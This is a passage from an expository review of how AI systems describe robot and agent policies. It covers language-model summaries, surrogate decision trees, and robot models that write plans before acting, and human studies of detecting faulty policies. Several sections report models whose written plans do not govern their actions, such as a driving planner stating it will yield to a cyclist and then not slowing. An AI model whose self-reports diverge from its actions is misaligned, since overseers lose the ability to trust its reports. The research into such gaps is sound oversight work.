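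The percentage of deliveries a sentence fits is a poor guide to whether it is safe to rely on. The first sentence fits all deliveries except the 1% in which the robot carries coffee over a keyboard. The third fits every delivery, including those, because the mug never touches the laptop.

A program that writes from recordings can easily produce the sentence "I never carry the mug over a laptop" without any mistake in its reasoning, even if the robot does this when the laptop is at the right-hand edge. If the program reads 50 random deliveries, there is a 61% chance that none of them has the laptop there, in which case the sentence is true of everything it read.

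### Why a shorter sentence usually covers less

Removing the mug from the waiting rule didn't make it less accurate, but few rules can be simplified so easily. Five predicates have 32 combinations, and the robot may wait or not wait in each, so there are $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, possible rules for waiting. Only 10 sentences have a single condition (each predicate or its opposite), and another 80 join two conditions with "and" or "or". Each of these 90 sentences describes one rule exactly. For nearly all the other rules, a sentence that short must be wrong about some combinations or leave unspecified what the robot does in them.

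The robot that gives the laptop too little weight shows what this costs. It goes around a laptop only if the detour adds less than half a metre. Suppose it also fails to recognise closed laptops. A laptop lies on the direct route in every situation, the detour is short enough in 80% of them, and the laptop is closed in 10%, independently of the detour. If the owner takes each sentence as the complete rule, the sentences do this well:

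| Sentence | Words | Situations it gets right |
|---|---|---|
| "I go around laptops" | 4 | 72% |
| "I go around laptops when this adds less than half a metre" | 12 | 92% |
| "I go around open laptops when this adds less than half a metre" | 13 | 100% |

Length is only a rough measure of how much a sentence tells the reader, since the single word "open" makes a difference of 8 percentage points here. The five-word sentence "I sometimes go around laptops" avoids being wrong by being vague, so the owner can't use it to predict what the robot will do on any particular delivery.

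An exact description of a real policy that works from camera images may be too long for anybody to finish reading, so somebody has to decide which exceptions to leave out. If the software leaves out the rarest ones first, it will omit the exception for the laptop at the edge of the table. The choice must therefore also take potential harm into account, as it does for heat maps of rewards.

### Summaries that a language model writes from rollouts

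Language models can describe behaviour without a fixed template. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) ran each policy for 50 episodes in simple grid worlds. A rule-based program turned every observation and action into words, such as "turn left", and GPT-4 Turbo summarised the resulting log.

The researchers generated ten summaries for each agent, converted them into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picked the summary fifth closest to the average. Summaries near the average tended to be general, while those further away included more details that applied only in particular contexts, so the fifth was a compromise. This method doesn't check whether a summary is true, so an error that appears in all ten would also be in the one chosen.

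Six experts, all graduate students who work on reinforcement learning, watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. The generated summaries covered 81% of the experts' points, counting a partial match as half. When the experts checked the generated points they hadn't made themselves, the overall score for correctness was 82%. For one agent, all the experts who assessed it rejected the statement that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". These scores measure agreement with people who had seen two minutes of behaviour, and both they and the language model can miss a rare fault.

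Admoni and colleagues then tested the summaries on 192 people, using three agents that had to find a key and unlock a door. One agent was competent, one could see only a small area around itself, and one acted at random. Most participants (75.5%) preferred the text to a HIGHLIGHTS video. But when they had to pick out the described agent from three short clips, their accuracy did not differ significantly between text and video for any of the agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). Even so, people who had read the text about the short-sighted agent were significantly more confident in their answers (p = 0.0008).

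The summary of the short-sighted agent did mention the agent's weakness, which was that it reacted only to nearby objects. Less encouragingly, several participants valued the text for explaining *why* an agent acted as it did, and one believed it had revealed the agent's code. But GPT-4 Turbo was given only captions of what the agent observed and did, so any reasons in its summaries were inferences.

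### What a language model assumes

A language model's explanation of an action may give the wrong reason because it assumes that the agent is behaving sensibly. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a clear case of this and a partial remedy in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*. They train a decision tree as a *surrogate*, a simpler model that imitates the policy. For any given state, the software follows the tree's yes-or-no tests to an action, translates those tests into text, and has a language model write an explanation from them.

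The method was tested in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble so that a medic can reach victims. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it ("rescue"), while others explored every room first ("search"). In some states, both kinds of agent would make the same move. GPT-4 explained 20 such moves for each kind of agent, and an expert checked whether each explanation identified the agent's strategy.

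| What GPT-4 received | Rescue agents | Search agents |
|---|---|---|
| Path through the tree | 90% | 90% |
| Recorded states and actions | 60% | 0% |
| No information about past behaviour | 70% | 0% |

Without the tree, GPT-4 assumed that the agents were trying to rescue people, even when it was given recordings of agents that ignored rubble. A language model could make the same mistake about the coffee robot. It has learned that people keep coffee away from laptops, so given a dozen deliveries in which the mug goes around a laptop, it would probably write that the robot avoids laptops.

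A surrogate tree doesn't necessarily prevent this, because a tree that tests for a laptop ahead would fit those deliveries as well as one that tests for distance from the edge. *Explaining Agent Behavior with Large Language Models* (2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, cautions that the tree only approximates the agent's real reasoning. The search-and-rescue agents followed hand-written strategies, which are probably easier to capture in a tree than the behaviour of a large neural network. The tree also needs structured inputs, such as a list of rooms and whether the agent has explored them, so the method won't work without changes on a vision-language-action model that works from images.

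### Can readers predict what happens next?

Zhang and colleagues had 29 people predict an agent's next move with and without an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction with explanations based on the tree were 4 times as high as with no explanation, 14 times as high as with explanations that the language model wrote from recorded states and actions, and 18 times as high as with a plain template version of the same tree path. People predicted about as well with the tree-based explanations as with a human expert's.

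If the odds with the tree-based text are 4 times those with no text but 14 times those with the text from recordings, then people did worse with the text from recordings than with no text. Yet they didn't significantly prefer the tree-based text to the text from recordings. In interviews, some said they had noticed that an explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been right for another agent.

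The researchers also asked participants to mark false or illogical statements, and found no significant relationship between the statements people marked and the ones that were false. They conclude that people can't reliably detect such errors, but the data are too limited to establish this. The estimated odds ratio was 1.6, with a standard error that implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 10. The study therefore gives no evidence that readers can spot false statements, though it could have missed a considerable ability to do so.

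In this test, each move came with an explanation. An owner who reads a description before deployment has a harder task, because they have to apply it to situations it may not cover. GPT-4 itself already had trouble predicting the next action from the tree-based text. When a rescue agent was about to reach its current goal, only 40% of GPT-4's predictions were right, because the path through the tree covered only the current move.

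### Trees, programs and text

If a decision tree is the source of the text, software could also show people the tree. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, a paper that first appeared in 2021, tested which format people understand best. Their system needs no surrogate, because the policy is itself a *differentiable decision tree*. In such a tree, each test gives a degree between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no:

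$$D = \sigma\big(\alpha(\vec{p}^{\,\top}\vec{x} - c)\big),$$

where $\vec{x}$ describes the situation, $\vec{p}$ and $c$ are learned numbers, $\alpha$ sets how sharp the test is, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Because the tests change smoothly, reinforcement learning can adjust them. Afterwards, the software rounds every test to a plain yes or no, so that people can read the tree.

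Rounding the tree to make it readable can change the robot's behaviour. If a test comes out at 0.55, the original tree gives 55% of the weight to one branch and 45% to the other, while the rounded tree always takes the first. The rounded tree is an exact description of the robot's behaviour only if the robot runs that tree.

For the user study, 231 people on Mechanical Turk watched a car on a simulated highway. They predicted its actions in four clips, then received an explanation of its policy and predicted four more. The explanation took one of four forms:

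- **Tree:** a diagram of the yes-or-no tests.
- **Program:** the same tests as if-else statements.
- **Text:** a description of the tree by a crowd worker.
- **Modified text:** that description in simpler language, with indentation.

Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that people gave about 1.1 more correct answers out of four with the tree than with the text (p < 0.01), and 1.3 more than with the modified text (p < 0.001). They also scored each person's improvement, weighting answers by confidence and subtracting points for wrong ones. Both the tree and the program led to higher improvement scores than the modified text, but people rated the modified text as significantly more useful than either the tree or the program.

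The results depended on computing experience. People with little of it improved more with the modified text than with the tree (p < 0.001) or the program (p < 0.05). One participant said that the program had made them "second guess" their initial choice. More experienced people gained more from trees and programs, and they rated the text as more useful by a smaller margin. The size of this effect is uncertain because participants rated their own experience and the researchers examined many combinations of formats, measures and personal traits. Even so, testing on engineers would be a poor way to choose a display for home robots.

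The researchers had kept only descriptions that matched their trees, so false statements don't explain why the text did poorly. Length may be part of the reason. The crowd workers' trees had at most four levels, and their highway descriptions averaged 92 words. A reader can follow one branch of a diagram and ignore the rest, but in a paragraph they have to find the relevant clause first.

### Text that comes before the policy

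The description can also come first, with the policy built from it. *InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) lets people teach a simulated racing car with demonstrations and instructions such as "slow down before turns". A language model expands the instructions into an English paragraph about how the policy should work, then turns the paragraph into a program with adjustable weights. The software fits these weights to the person's driving. The person can read the paragraph as a summary of the car's strategy and run the policy from any position on the track.

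The paragraph is closely tied to the program, but it describes only the program's structure and some constants, not the weights that the car learns from the demonstrations. For the coffee robot, such a summary might be "I steer according to the distance to the laptop and the distance to the edge of the table". That would remain true even if training had reduced the weight on the laptop to zero. The owner would have to use the rollouts to find out whether it had, which is possible because they can start one with the laptop anywhere.

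In a study with 34 people, most with little or no experience developing AI, cars taught this way drove more robustly than cars with an ordinary neural network that learned from demonstrations alone. Only the people who taught cars this way could give instructions, so the study doesn't show that the summary caused the improvement.

### Describing planned contact with a person

A description of one planned motion can be far more specific than a description of a whole policy, which is particularly useful when the robot is about to touch somebody. *CoRI* (Wang, Küçüktabak and colleagues, 2025) generates spoken descriptions from a camera image and a planned path that includes the arm's speed and the force it will apply, without any information about the task.

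The system first cuts the robot's path into segments wherever the gripper opens or closes, contact force starts or stops, or the arm pauses for more than two seconds. It draws each segment over a faded copy of the camera image, with brighter green for faster movement and a scale from cyan to purple for force. GPT-4o answers simple questions about the drawing, such as where on the body the force will be, then infers what the robot is trying to do and whether the person needs to help. A second language model then writes one sentence per segment.

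In a test of CoRI with 16 people, two real robots rubbed a dry washcloth along the person's arm, moved a fake razor over it, or brought a spoonful of food. Each task had two versions. In one version of the washing task, for example, the robot pressed harder as it moved from wrist to elbow, while in the other it kept the pressure constant and continued faster towards the shoulder. Each person experienced every version with CoRI's sentences, with a scripted "I'm moving towards your [body part]", and in silence.

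Participants rated CoRI significantly higher than the script on all six questions, including how well they understood what the robot was going to do and how confident they felt predicting its next action. On those two questions, they also rated it significantly higher than silence (p < 0.01 for every comparison). But participants did not have to make any predictions, and text can raise confidence without a matching gain in accuracy, as it did for the short-sighted agent in the study by Admoni and colleagues.

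Wang and colleagues also checked each sentence against a full description they had written of the motion. They used a language model to estimate the probability that the sentence followed from the description.

| | Washing | Shaving | Feeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoRI | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Scripted sentence | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| One-sentence summary of the full description | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

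This check penalises false statements but not vague ones. "I am going to move the washcloth along your arm" follows from the full description and would probably score well, even though it leaves out the increasing pressure. The planned motions were also all appropriate to the task. If a faulty plan pressed the razor too hard, GPT-4o would have the force data to report the excess pressure, but it might still describe the motion as an ordinary shave, just as GPT-4 took the search agents for rescuers.

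In the study, the robot spoke its first sentence before moving and the rest while moving, but software could show a person all the sentences before the arm starts. CoRI works only with paths planned in advance, partly because its two language models are too slow to keep up with a policy that chooses each short movement as it goes. Wang and colleagues suggest running such a policy in a parallel simulation to obtain a path. The text would then describe a single simulated demonstration.

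## Plans and reasons written by the robot's own model

Templates, surrogate trees and CoRI are all separate from the policy they describe. Some recent vision-language-action models (VLAs) write a plan or some reasoning themselves before they pick actions. The coffee robot's model might write "The laptop is in the middle of the table. Next, carry the mug around it on the right", and then output a second or two of arm movement.

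The robot's model writes a self-report of its plans and reasons from the camera image and the instruction, before there is any movement to describe. An outside program instead works from something the policy has already produced, such as recorded actions or a planned path. The model can mention any object it recognises without a designer having to write a predicate for it, but nothing checks the self-report against what the arm does next.

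### How a model writes before it acts

Language models often solve hard problems more reliably if they write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called *chain of thought*. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a robot model to do something similar. Before an action, it writes a plan, the current subtask, the next motion and visual features such as the positions of objects. For training, the researchers used other pretrained models to help label existing robot recordings with this kind of text. The robot model learned to predict the text piece by piece, followed by codes for the robot's movement.

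If $o$ stands for the image and instruction, $z$ for the text and $a$ for the action, the model produces a text and an action with probability

$$\pi(a, z \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid z, o).$$

The last factor contains both $z$ and $o$, so the model can base its action on the text, the image, or any mixture of the two, and training doesn't determine which. Suppose a labelling program adds "go around the laptop" to each of the owner's dozen coffee lessons. The robot can learn to write that sentence and, separately, to follow the right-hand edge of the table, because both habits fit every lesson.

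Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system made of two models. Given the instruction "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London", a planning model checks the weather forecast and produces steps such as packing the rain jacket. A vision-language-action model then splits each step into pieces lasting a few seconds, and can write out basic motions such as closing the gripper. In one sample, it writes that the next step is to pick up a yellow tennis ball with the left hand, then lists how the arms and wrists will move. Real robots made considerably more progress on long tasks with this writing switched on. Google DeepMind also claims that the text lets people predict the robot's next steps and improves trust and safety, but offers only qualitative evidence for this.

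*Joint Action Language Modelling for Transparent Policy Execution* (Wulff, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes text mainly for the people around the robot. The researchers trained the model, which has about 3 billion parameters, on recordings of a robot arm pushing coloured blocks around a board. For each image, it produces a short statement, such as "move green circle towards center", and a movement. In some set-ups, writing the statement made the movements more like the recorded ones. For example, when the model had extra training on questions about robot scenes, writing the statement raised the average cosine similarity between predicted and recorded movements from 0.01 to 0.16. Even the better movements were mostly poor matches, since 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. The researchers compared the outputs with recordings but did not run them on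 a robot.

Wulff and colleagues also tried both orders, and the movements matched slightly better when they came before the statement. But the model generates its output one piece at a time, so a movement that comes first cannot depend on the words that follow. The statement may still describe the movement correctly, since the model has already produced it, but editing the statement would not change the movement. They caution that nothing guarantees a match between the statement and the movement in either order.

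### What a reader has to assume

An owner who reads the model's plans and reasons before deployment assumes that the robot's actions will follow them. The model writes new text for each situation, often every few seconds, so the owner is also assuming that it would write similar text in situations they haven't tried.

Most of the experiments test whether the robot's actions follow its text. Researchers can compare the stated step with the motion, change the text to see whether the motion changes, or remove the text to see whether the robot does worse. If the coffee robot writes "carry the mug around the laptop on the right" and then does so, it passes the comparison, but so would a robot that goes right regardless of its text. If somebody changes "right" to "left" and the mug still goes right, the text did not determine the route.

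### Comparing the stated step with the motion

In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated arm and generates new text before every ten-step burst of movement. They ran it for 1,509 episodes on LIBERO-Plus, a set of tabletop tasks with altered textures, lighting and surrounding objects. Of the texts it generated, 81% included an intention to grasp or release something. In the bursts that followed these texts, the gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and moved by no more than 2 millimetres in the other 76.1%.

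Many of the cases in which the gripper didn't move may be harmless, since the model can write "grasp the bowl" while the arm is still approaching it. That doesn't explain the movements in the wrong direction. When the model wrote an instruction to release an object, the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened. The robot still completed 79% of its tasks, so its text could be a poor guide to what the gripper would do even when the policy worked.

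Driving models have similar problems. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained planners that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre, name it and then output a path. They counted a text as consistent only if it passed five checks, including whether the description fits the camera image and whether the path fits the justification. They tested the planners on about 20,000 driving situations from Germany; none of the training data came from there.

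| How the planner was trained | All five links consistent | Path fits the justification |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 27.7% | 43.2% |
| Further training for accurate paths | 43.4% | 59.1% |
| Further training for accurate paths and consistent text | 61.4% | 71.1% |

The last planner's paths were about 4% less accurate than those of the planner trained only for accuracy. Its consistency score may be too high, because Google's Gemini model judged the final texts and the training reward came from a smaller model trained to imitate Gemini's judgements.

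Foutter and colleagues point out that consistency is necessary but not sufficient, because a planner can write text that fits the scene and the path perfectly while computing the path without using that text. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *VLADriveBench* by comparing models' text with their driving and by changing the text. Of the three driving models they tested, ORION's text agreed best with its driving but had no real influence on it. Alpamayo 1.5's text agreed less well but strongly affected where the car went.

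### Changing the text

Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, changed object names in DeepThinkVLA's text, in the instruction, or in both. They used ten simulated tasks that share one scene, so the robot cannot identify its task from the camera image alone. Each row of this table covers 600 episodes.

| Instruction | Text before acting | Success |
|---|---|---|
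| Correct | Written by the model | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong object names | 76.5% |
| Wrong object names | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong object names | Correct | 59.3% |

Replacing the text in the third row with correct text raised success by 48 percentage points and helped in all ten tasks, so the text affects what this robot does. The researchers had predicted that correct text would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it remained 38 points short.

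The second row is more worrying for someone reading the robot's text, because the robot still did the instructed task about three times out of four when the text named the wrong object. This may overstate how readily the robot ignores its text, since most of the substituted names belonged to objects that were not in the scene. In one run, the researchers changed "stove" in the text to "cream cheese box", which was in the scene, and the robot picked up the box. In three other sets of tasks, where the image reveals more of the goal, wrong names lowered success by only 3 to 6 points.

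Karnik and colleagues made broader changes to the same model's text over 100 episodes, and left the instructions alone:

| Text given to the model | Success |
|---|---|
| Its own | 86% |
| Corrected | 89% |
| Wrong about what the gripper is holding | 87% |
| Intended action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The edits changed the robot's gripper commands in 19% to 27% of the affected bursts, but not toward what the new text described. Reversing the intended action changed fewer commands than replacing the whole text with gibberish did.

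These results are compatible with those of Trinh and colleagues. With only 100 episodes, the experiment could have missed a drop of several points, which is all they found on most tasks with a correct instruction. DeepThinkVLA's text seems to affect which object it handles, mainly when the image leaves this open, but what the text says about the gripper seems to have little effect. The coffee robot's "go around the laptop" describes how to move with an object it has already picked up, so that text might have little effect too.

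Alpamayo 1.5 responds better to changes in its text. In one example from Karnik and colleagues, the car approached a left turn with a yellow arrow, but the model wrote that it should accelerate because the light for going straight was green. When they substituted text about stopping for the arrow, the planned path slowed to a stop. They then built a system that predicts whether the text will be wrong before the model finishes writing it, and steers the model towards better wording. The share of texts that another AI model judged correct rose from 76% to 90%. On the 300 simulated drives that had gone worst, the number with a collision fell from 46 (15.3%) to 32 (10.7%). Over all 888 drives, the change was small and not significant.

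The researchers also report that the car braked more after statements about braking. Steering increased the number of such statements from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total change in speed after them went from −8.4 to −24.0 metres per second. If these totals are sums over all the statements, the car slowed by less than half a centimetre per second per statement on average. The fall in collisions is more convincing evidence that the text affects the driving.

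### Removing the text

DeepThinkVLA did no worse without any text, but the robots in Google DeepMind's tests did better on long tasks with text. The effect may depend on how capable the model is. According to *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026), writing out the reasoning first can make stronger VLAs perform worse.

Performance is an indirect measure of whether the text affects what the robot does. The coffee robot could deliver every mug with or without its text but take a different route in each case, and the text could then matter a great deal for the laptop's safety. Conversely, a robot may fail without its text only because it has never had to act without any. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or hold back, and found that removing its reasoning made it intervene almost always. Tests that cut the reasoning short overstated how much the decisions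 depended on its content, because they also disrupted the format the model was used to. Compared with neutral filler text, the content had a modest effect. The gibberish row above is a similar control.

A finer version of this test forces the model to act partway through its text. *Fast ECoT* (2025) measures how far each early action is from the one the model takes after finishing. A large distance means that the remaining text matters. When the model had written no reasoning, its action was already close to its final one. The paper suggests this is because the model started out as one that acted without reasoning. It also tests a faster version that writes and acts at the same time, so the text can lag behind the motion. This version's actions generally depended less on the text.

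### Making the actions match the plan

If a model's plans are better than its movements, software can look for movements that carry out the plan. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do What You Say*, built such a system, called SEAL, after noticing that their robot model would plan to pick up the soup and then grasp the cream cheese. On familiar tasks its plans were always right in one set of tests, and most failures came from the movements. SEAL works in four steps:

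1. The model writes the next step of its plan.
2. It generates ten possible sequences of actions for that step.
3. A simulator predicts how each sequence would end.
4. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence that passes.

This helps only if at least one of the ten sequences matches the plan. If 40% of the model's sequences match, ten independent samples include a match more than 99% of the time, but if only 5% match, they include one about 40% of the time. In simulated tests, SEAL succeeded on 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. When the researchers changed the background and camera position, it succeeded on 45%, over 17 percentage points more than the next-best method.

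The prediction step was unusually reliable because the researchers used the same simulator to predict the outcomes and to run the tests. On a real robot, the predictions would have to come from a learned world model or a digital twin, which would introduce errors. GPT-4o is also given only the first image of the episode and the predicted final one. If the coffee robot's plan is "take the mug to the far end of the table", a sequence that carries the mug over the laptop's keyboard ends in the same place as one that goes around it, so both pass the check. To reject the first sequence, the plan would have to mention the laptop and the software would have to check the whole route.

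### Text about situations nobody has tried

Even if a robot follows its text perfectly, a plan it wrote for a laptop in the middle of the table doesn't show what it would write for one at the edge. The text can vary even for a single image. To train their monitoring system, Karnik and colleagues had each model write six texts per scene and kept the scenes in which these contradicted each other, collecting more than 47,000 such texts from each model. They made the writing more random than normal because the six texts were often nearly identical at the normal setting. An owner who reads one text at the normal setting would therefore see no sign that the model could easily have written the opposite.

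Foutter and colleagues tested the text that planners write in rare situations by editing hazards such as fires, falling cyclists and oncoming cars into 66 driving scenes. Their most consistent planner responded appropriately to the hazard in its text in 18% of scenes and in its path in 32%. In only 7.6% of scenes were both appropriate and the hazard given as the reason in the text, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield to a cyclist and then steered without slowing down.

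No planner had seen AI-edited images in training, so the low scores may partly reflect the editing. They still suggest that a model's sensible text about ordinary roads is weak evidence of what it will write or do when something unusual happens.

### How much to rely on the text

The text is easy to obtain, because an owner needs only an image of a situation to see the model's first plan for it. They could photograph the table with the laptop in twenty places and read twenty plans without a simulator. The text is also specific to this laptop and this delivery, whereas a summary of a whole policy has to leave out most exceptions. People can also correct the text in words. Trinh and colleagues report that in an experiment by Zawalski and colleagues, rewriting the text according to a person's feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. A video or a heat map of rewards can't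 be edited this way to change what the robot does next.

However, a robot can write a plausible plan and then act differently. The coffee robot learned to write "go around the laptop" while following the right-hand edge. If the laptop is at that edge, the robot will probably write the same sentence and then carry the mug over the keyboard. All twenty of the owner's photographs would produce reassuring plans. A summary of recorded deliveries might include the fault, because it depends on what the arm did.

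Improving the text can make the problem worse by giving readers more reason to trust a robot that fails just as often. When Karnik and colleagues steered DeepThinkVLA's writing, the share of its statements about what the gripper was holding that were correct rose from 69% to 90%, but its success rate stayed at about 78%.

For a model whose actions demonstrably respond to its text, such as Alpamayo 1.5, reading plans for many situations seems a reasonable way to decide which situations to simulate. For a model like DeepThinkVLA, the owner should give the text little weight unless a rollout of the same situation confirms it. Future robots may not write any text for their owners to read, because writing takes time. *Reasoning Without Inference Cost* (2026) uses reasoning text only to shape the model during training, and the deployed robot writes none.

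None of these experiments tested whether people can detect a faulty policy by reading its text. The closest evidence comes from four annotators who checked 100 driving texts for Foutter and colleagues. They judged whether the parts of each example, including the path the car would take, fitted together. Their agreement was moderate to good, with an average Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.69 depending on the link between parts, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. An owner with only the text would have to judge the robot without seeing that path.

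## Whether these displays help people detect errors

The coffee robot's owner could read twenty plans, watch ten clips and look through a list of features, and still approve a robot that follows the right-hand edge of the table. Experiments could show which displays make this mistake less likely, but many of them measure something else. Four outcomes are easy to confuse:

- **Feeling informed:** People say that they understand the robot or know enough about it.
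- **Predicting behaviour:** People correctly say what the robot will do in a situation they haven't seen.
- **Trusting appropriately:** People rely on the robot only where it performs well.
- **Detecting a fault:** People reject a faulty policy without also rejecting sound ones.

A fluent but false sentence can make an owner feel informed. An owner who knows that the robot follows the right-hand edge of the table can draw its route perfectly on an empty table without considering that a laptop might be in its path. An owner who rightly trusts the robot less with full mugs than with empty ones may still let it carry a half-full mug over the keyboard.

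Researchers can measure whether people feel informed with just a questionnaire, as Wang and colleagues did for CoRI. *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations* (2020) describes a study in which 100 crowd workers read explanations of a robot's routes across three grid maps, then rated how well they understood each explanation and whether they trusted it to be correct. Every route was optimal, so the study didn't test whether participants would have trusted a bad route less.

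Narayan and the 2017 driving study used predictions because they have right and wrong answers. *Do Robots Need Body Language?* (2026) describes a useful way to measure predictions, confidence and trust separately. After each ten-second clip of a moving robot, participants say what it will do next, how confident they are and how far they would trust it around people. Researchers can then check whether a signal raises confidence or trust without improving predictions.

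### Hits and false alarms

Even a study that asks people to find faults can mislead if it reports only how many judgements were correct. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 policies, 20 of which are faulty. Here, hits are faulty policies that the reviewer flags, and false alarms are sound policies that the reviewer flags.

| | Without the display | With the display |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (out of 20 faulty policies) | 10 | 6 |
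| False alarms (out of 80 sound policies) | 20 | 4 |
| Correct judgements | 70% | 82% |
| Faulty policies approved | 10 | 14 |

The display raises reviewers' accuracy by 12 percentage points, but four more faulty robots are approved and go into people's homes. Accuracy rises because sound policies outnumber faulty ones four to one, so the 16 false alarms that the display prevents outweigh the four additional faulty policies that reviewers miss. With that ratio, a reviewer who approved every policy without looking would be 80% accurate.

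Which result is better depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If approving a faulty policy is $k$ times as bad as rejecting a sound one, the total harm is $10k + 20$ without the display and $14k + 4$ with it, so the display makes things worse when $k$ is greater than 4. For a robot that carries hot coffee over laptops, $k$ is probably much greater than 4.

The display in this example does make the reviewer better at telling faulty policies from sound ones. Sensitivity (d′), the measure that Rosen and colleagues used for collisions, rises from 0.67 to 1.12. But the reviewer also becomes much more willing to approve policies. If they were stricter, the same sensitivity would let them catch 10 faulty policies, as before, while wrongly flagging only about 10 sound ones instead of 20. Readers can see this only if a study reports hits and false alarms separately.

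### People judging exact rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked people to decide whether a set of rules would keep a robot team out of trouble. They wrote the rules in *signal temporal logic*, which resembles the linear temporal logic of ASQ-IT's queries but adds measured quantities and time limits. A rule for the coffee robot might be

$$G_{[0,60]}(d > 10) \wedge F_{[0,60]}(x > 180),$$

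where $d$ is the mug's distance from the laptop and $x$ is how far it has travelled down the table, both in centimetres. $G$ and $F$ mean the same as in those queries, but the subscripts limit them to the first 60 seconds. The mug must therefore stay more than 10 centimetres from the laptop throughout, and at some point get past the 180-centimetre mark.

The rule allows the robot to carry the mug to the far end and straight back, or to deliver it upside down, even though it looks fine. An owner who wants coffee should reject it, and finding one such plan is reason enough. To approve the rule safely, the owner would have to check that it allows no bad plans.

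In the experiment, a blue team in a grid world had to reach a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red opponents. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, which was valid only if every plan that satisfied it would win. They chose one of three answers: the specification was valid, no plan could satisfy it, or some plan that satisfied it would lose. Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases drawn at random from a set of 60. They earned 67 cents for each correct answer, and the top scorers also received a bonus.

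Siu and colleagues presented the specifications in three formats: raw formulas, indented English text and decision trees. People answered 45% of the questions correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did the length of the specification or how deeply its conditions were nested. Participants tended to prefer the text.

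Half the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Picking one of the three answers at random would have scored about 33%. The 45% score somewhat understates how well people would have done at just approving or rejecting specifications, because rejecting an invalid one for the wrong reason earned no credit. People judged valid specifications correctly more often than not (d = 0.82, a large effect), but they usually misjudged those that allowed the blue team to lose (d = −1.12). Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

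Confidence was almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones, since people were less than a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right. The 13 participants who knew formal methods, the field that uses such logics, were very confident both when they were right and when they were wrong. Familiarity with the field correlated weakly with higher scores (ρ = 0.28).

These results are a bad sign for written descriptions of policies. A specification of this kind is exact, so participants didn't face the false or vague sentences that a language model might produce, but they still overlooked the ways a plan could follow the rules and lose. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

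### Making people check their answers

Perhaps people would do better if they had to work through examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues tested this in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (2024) with a similar game, in which one robot had to reach a goal within 30 steps and stay clear of opponents. Before answering "valid", people in the active groups had to draw three routes that obeyed the specification and won. Before answering "invalid", they had to draw one that obeyed it and lost. For one of these groups, software rejected any route that broke the specification. A control group answered without having to draw any routes.

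| | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, without feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

There were only two possible answers this time, so guessing would give 50%. All three groups did significantly better than that, but they did not differ significantly from one another. After Hurley and colleagues excluded people who had given up, each group had only about 15 members, and a comparison that small would often miss a difference of less than about 16 percentage points. The experiment therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit, but people took about twice as long for an apparent gain of 4 or 5 points.

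The routes people drew help explain why checking did so little. In the group without feedback, 34% of the routes broke the specification they were supposed to illustrate. When a specification was invalid, people who got the answer *wrong* were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They had apparently understood the rules, found three winning routes and concluded that every route would win. This is the same mistake as approving the coffee robot after three faultless deliveries. Some people who correctly rejected a specification had relied on a losing route that the specification didn't allow.

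Participants in the new study did not show the earlier tendency to approve invalid specifications. Whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy, even though the specifications were longer than those in the 2023 study. The reason is unclear. The new study offered two answer choices instead of three and excluded people who made little effort, and either change might have contributed. Confidence again predicted accuracy poorly, with no significant difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in any group.

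One participant described imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and checking whether the rules would stop it, which seems a better method. The coffee robot's owner could similarly imagine that the robot is trying to ruin the laptop. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software might automatically find such edge cases and show them to people, much like the failure searches described earlier, but they did not test this.

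### Errors in a plan for several robots

In *STL*, participants only judged the rules. *CE-MRS* (Schneider, Wu and colleagues, 2024) also let participants repair what they thought was wrong. Its software assigns seven tasks, such as clearing debris or rescuing people, to four emergency vehicles, based on a description of what each vehicle can do and what each task requires. The researchers put five errors into this description in four of the six scenarios and left it correct in the other two.

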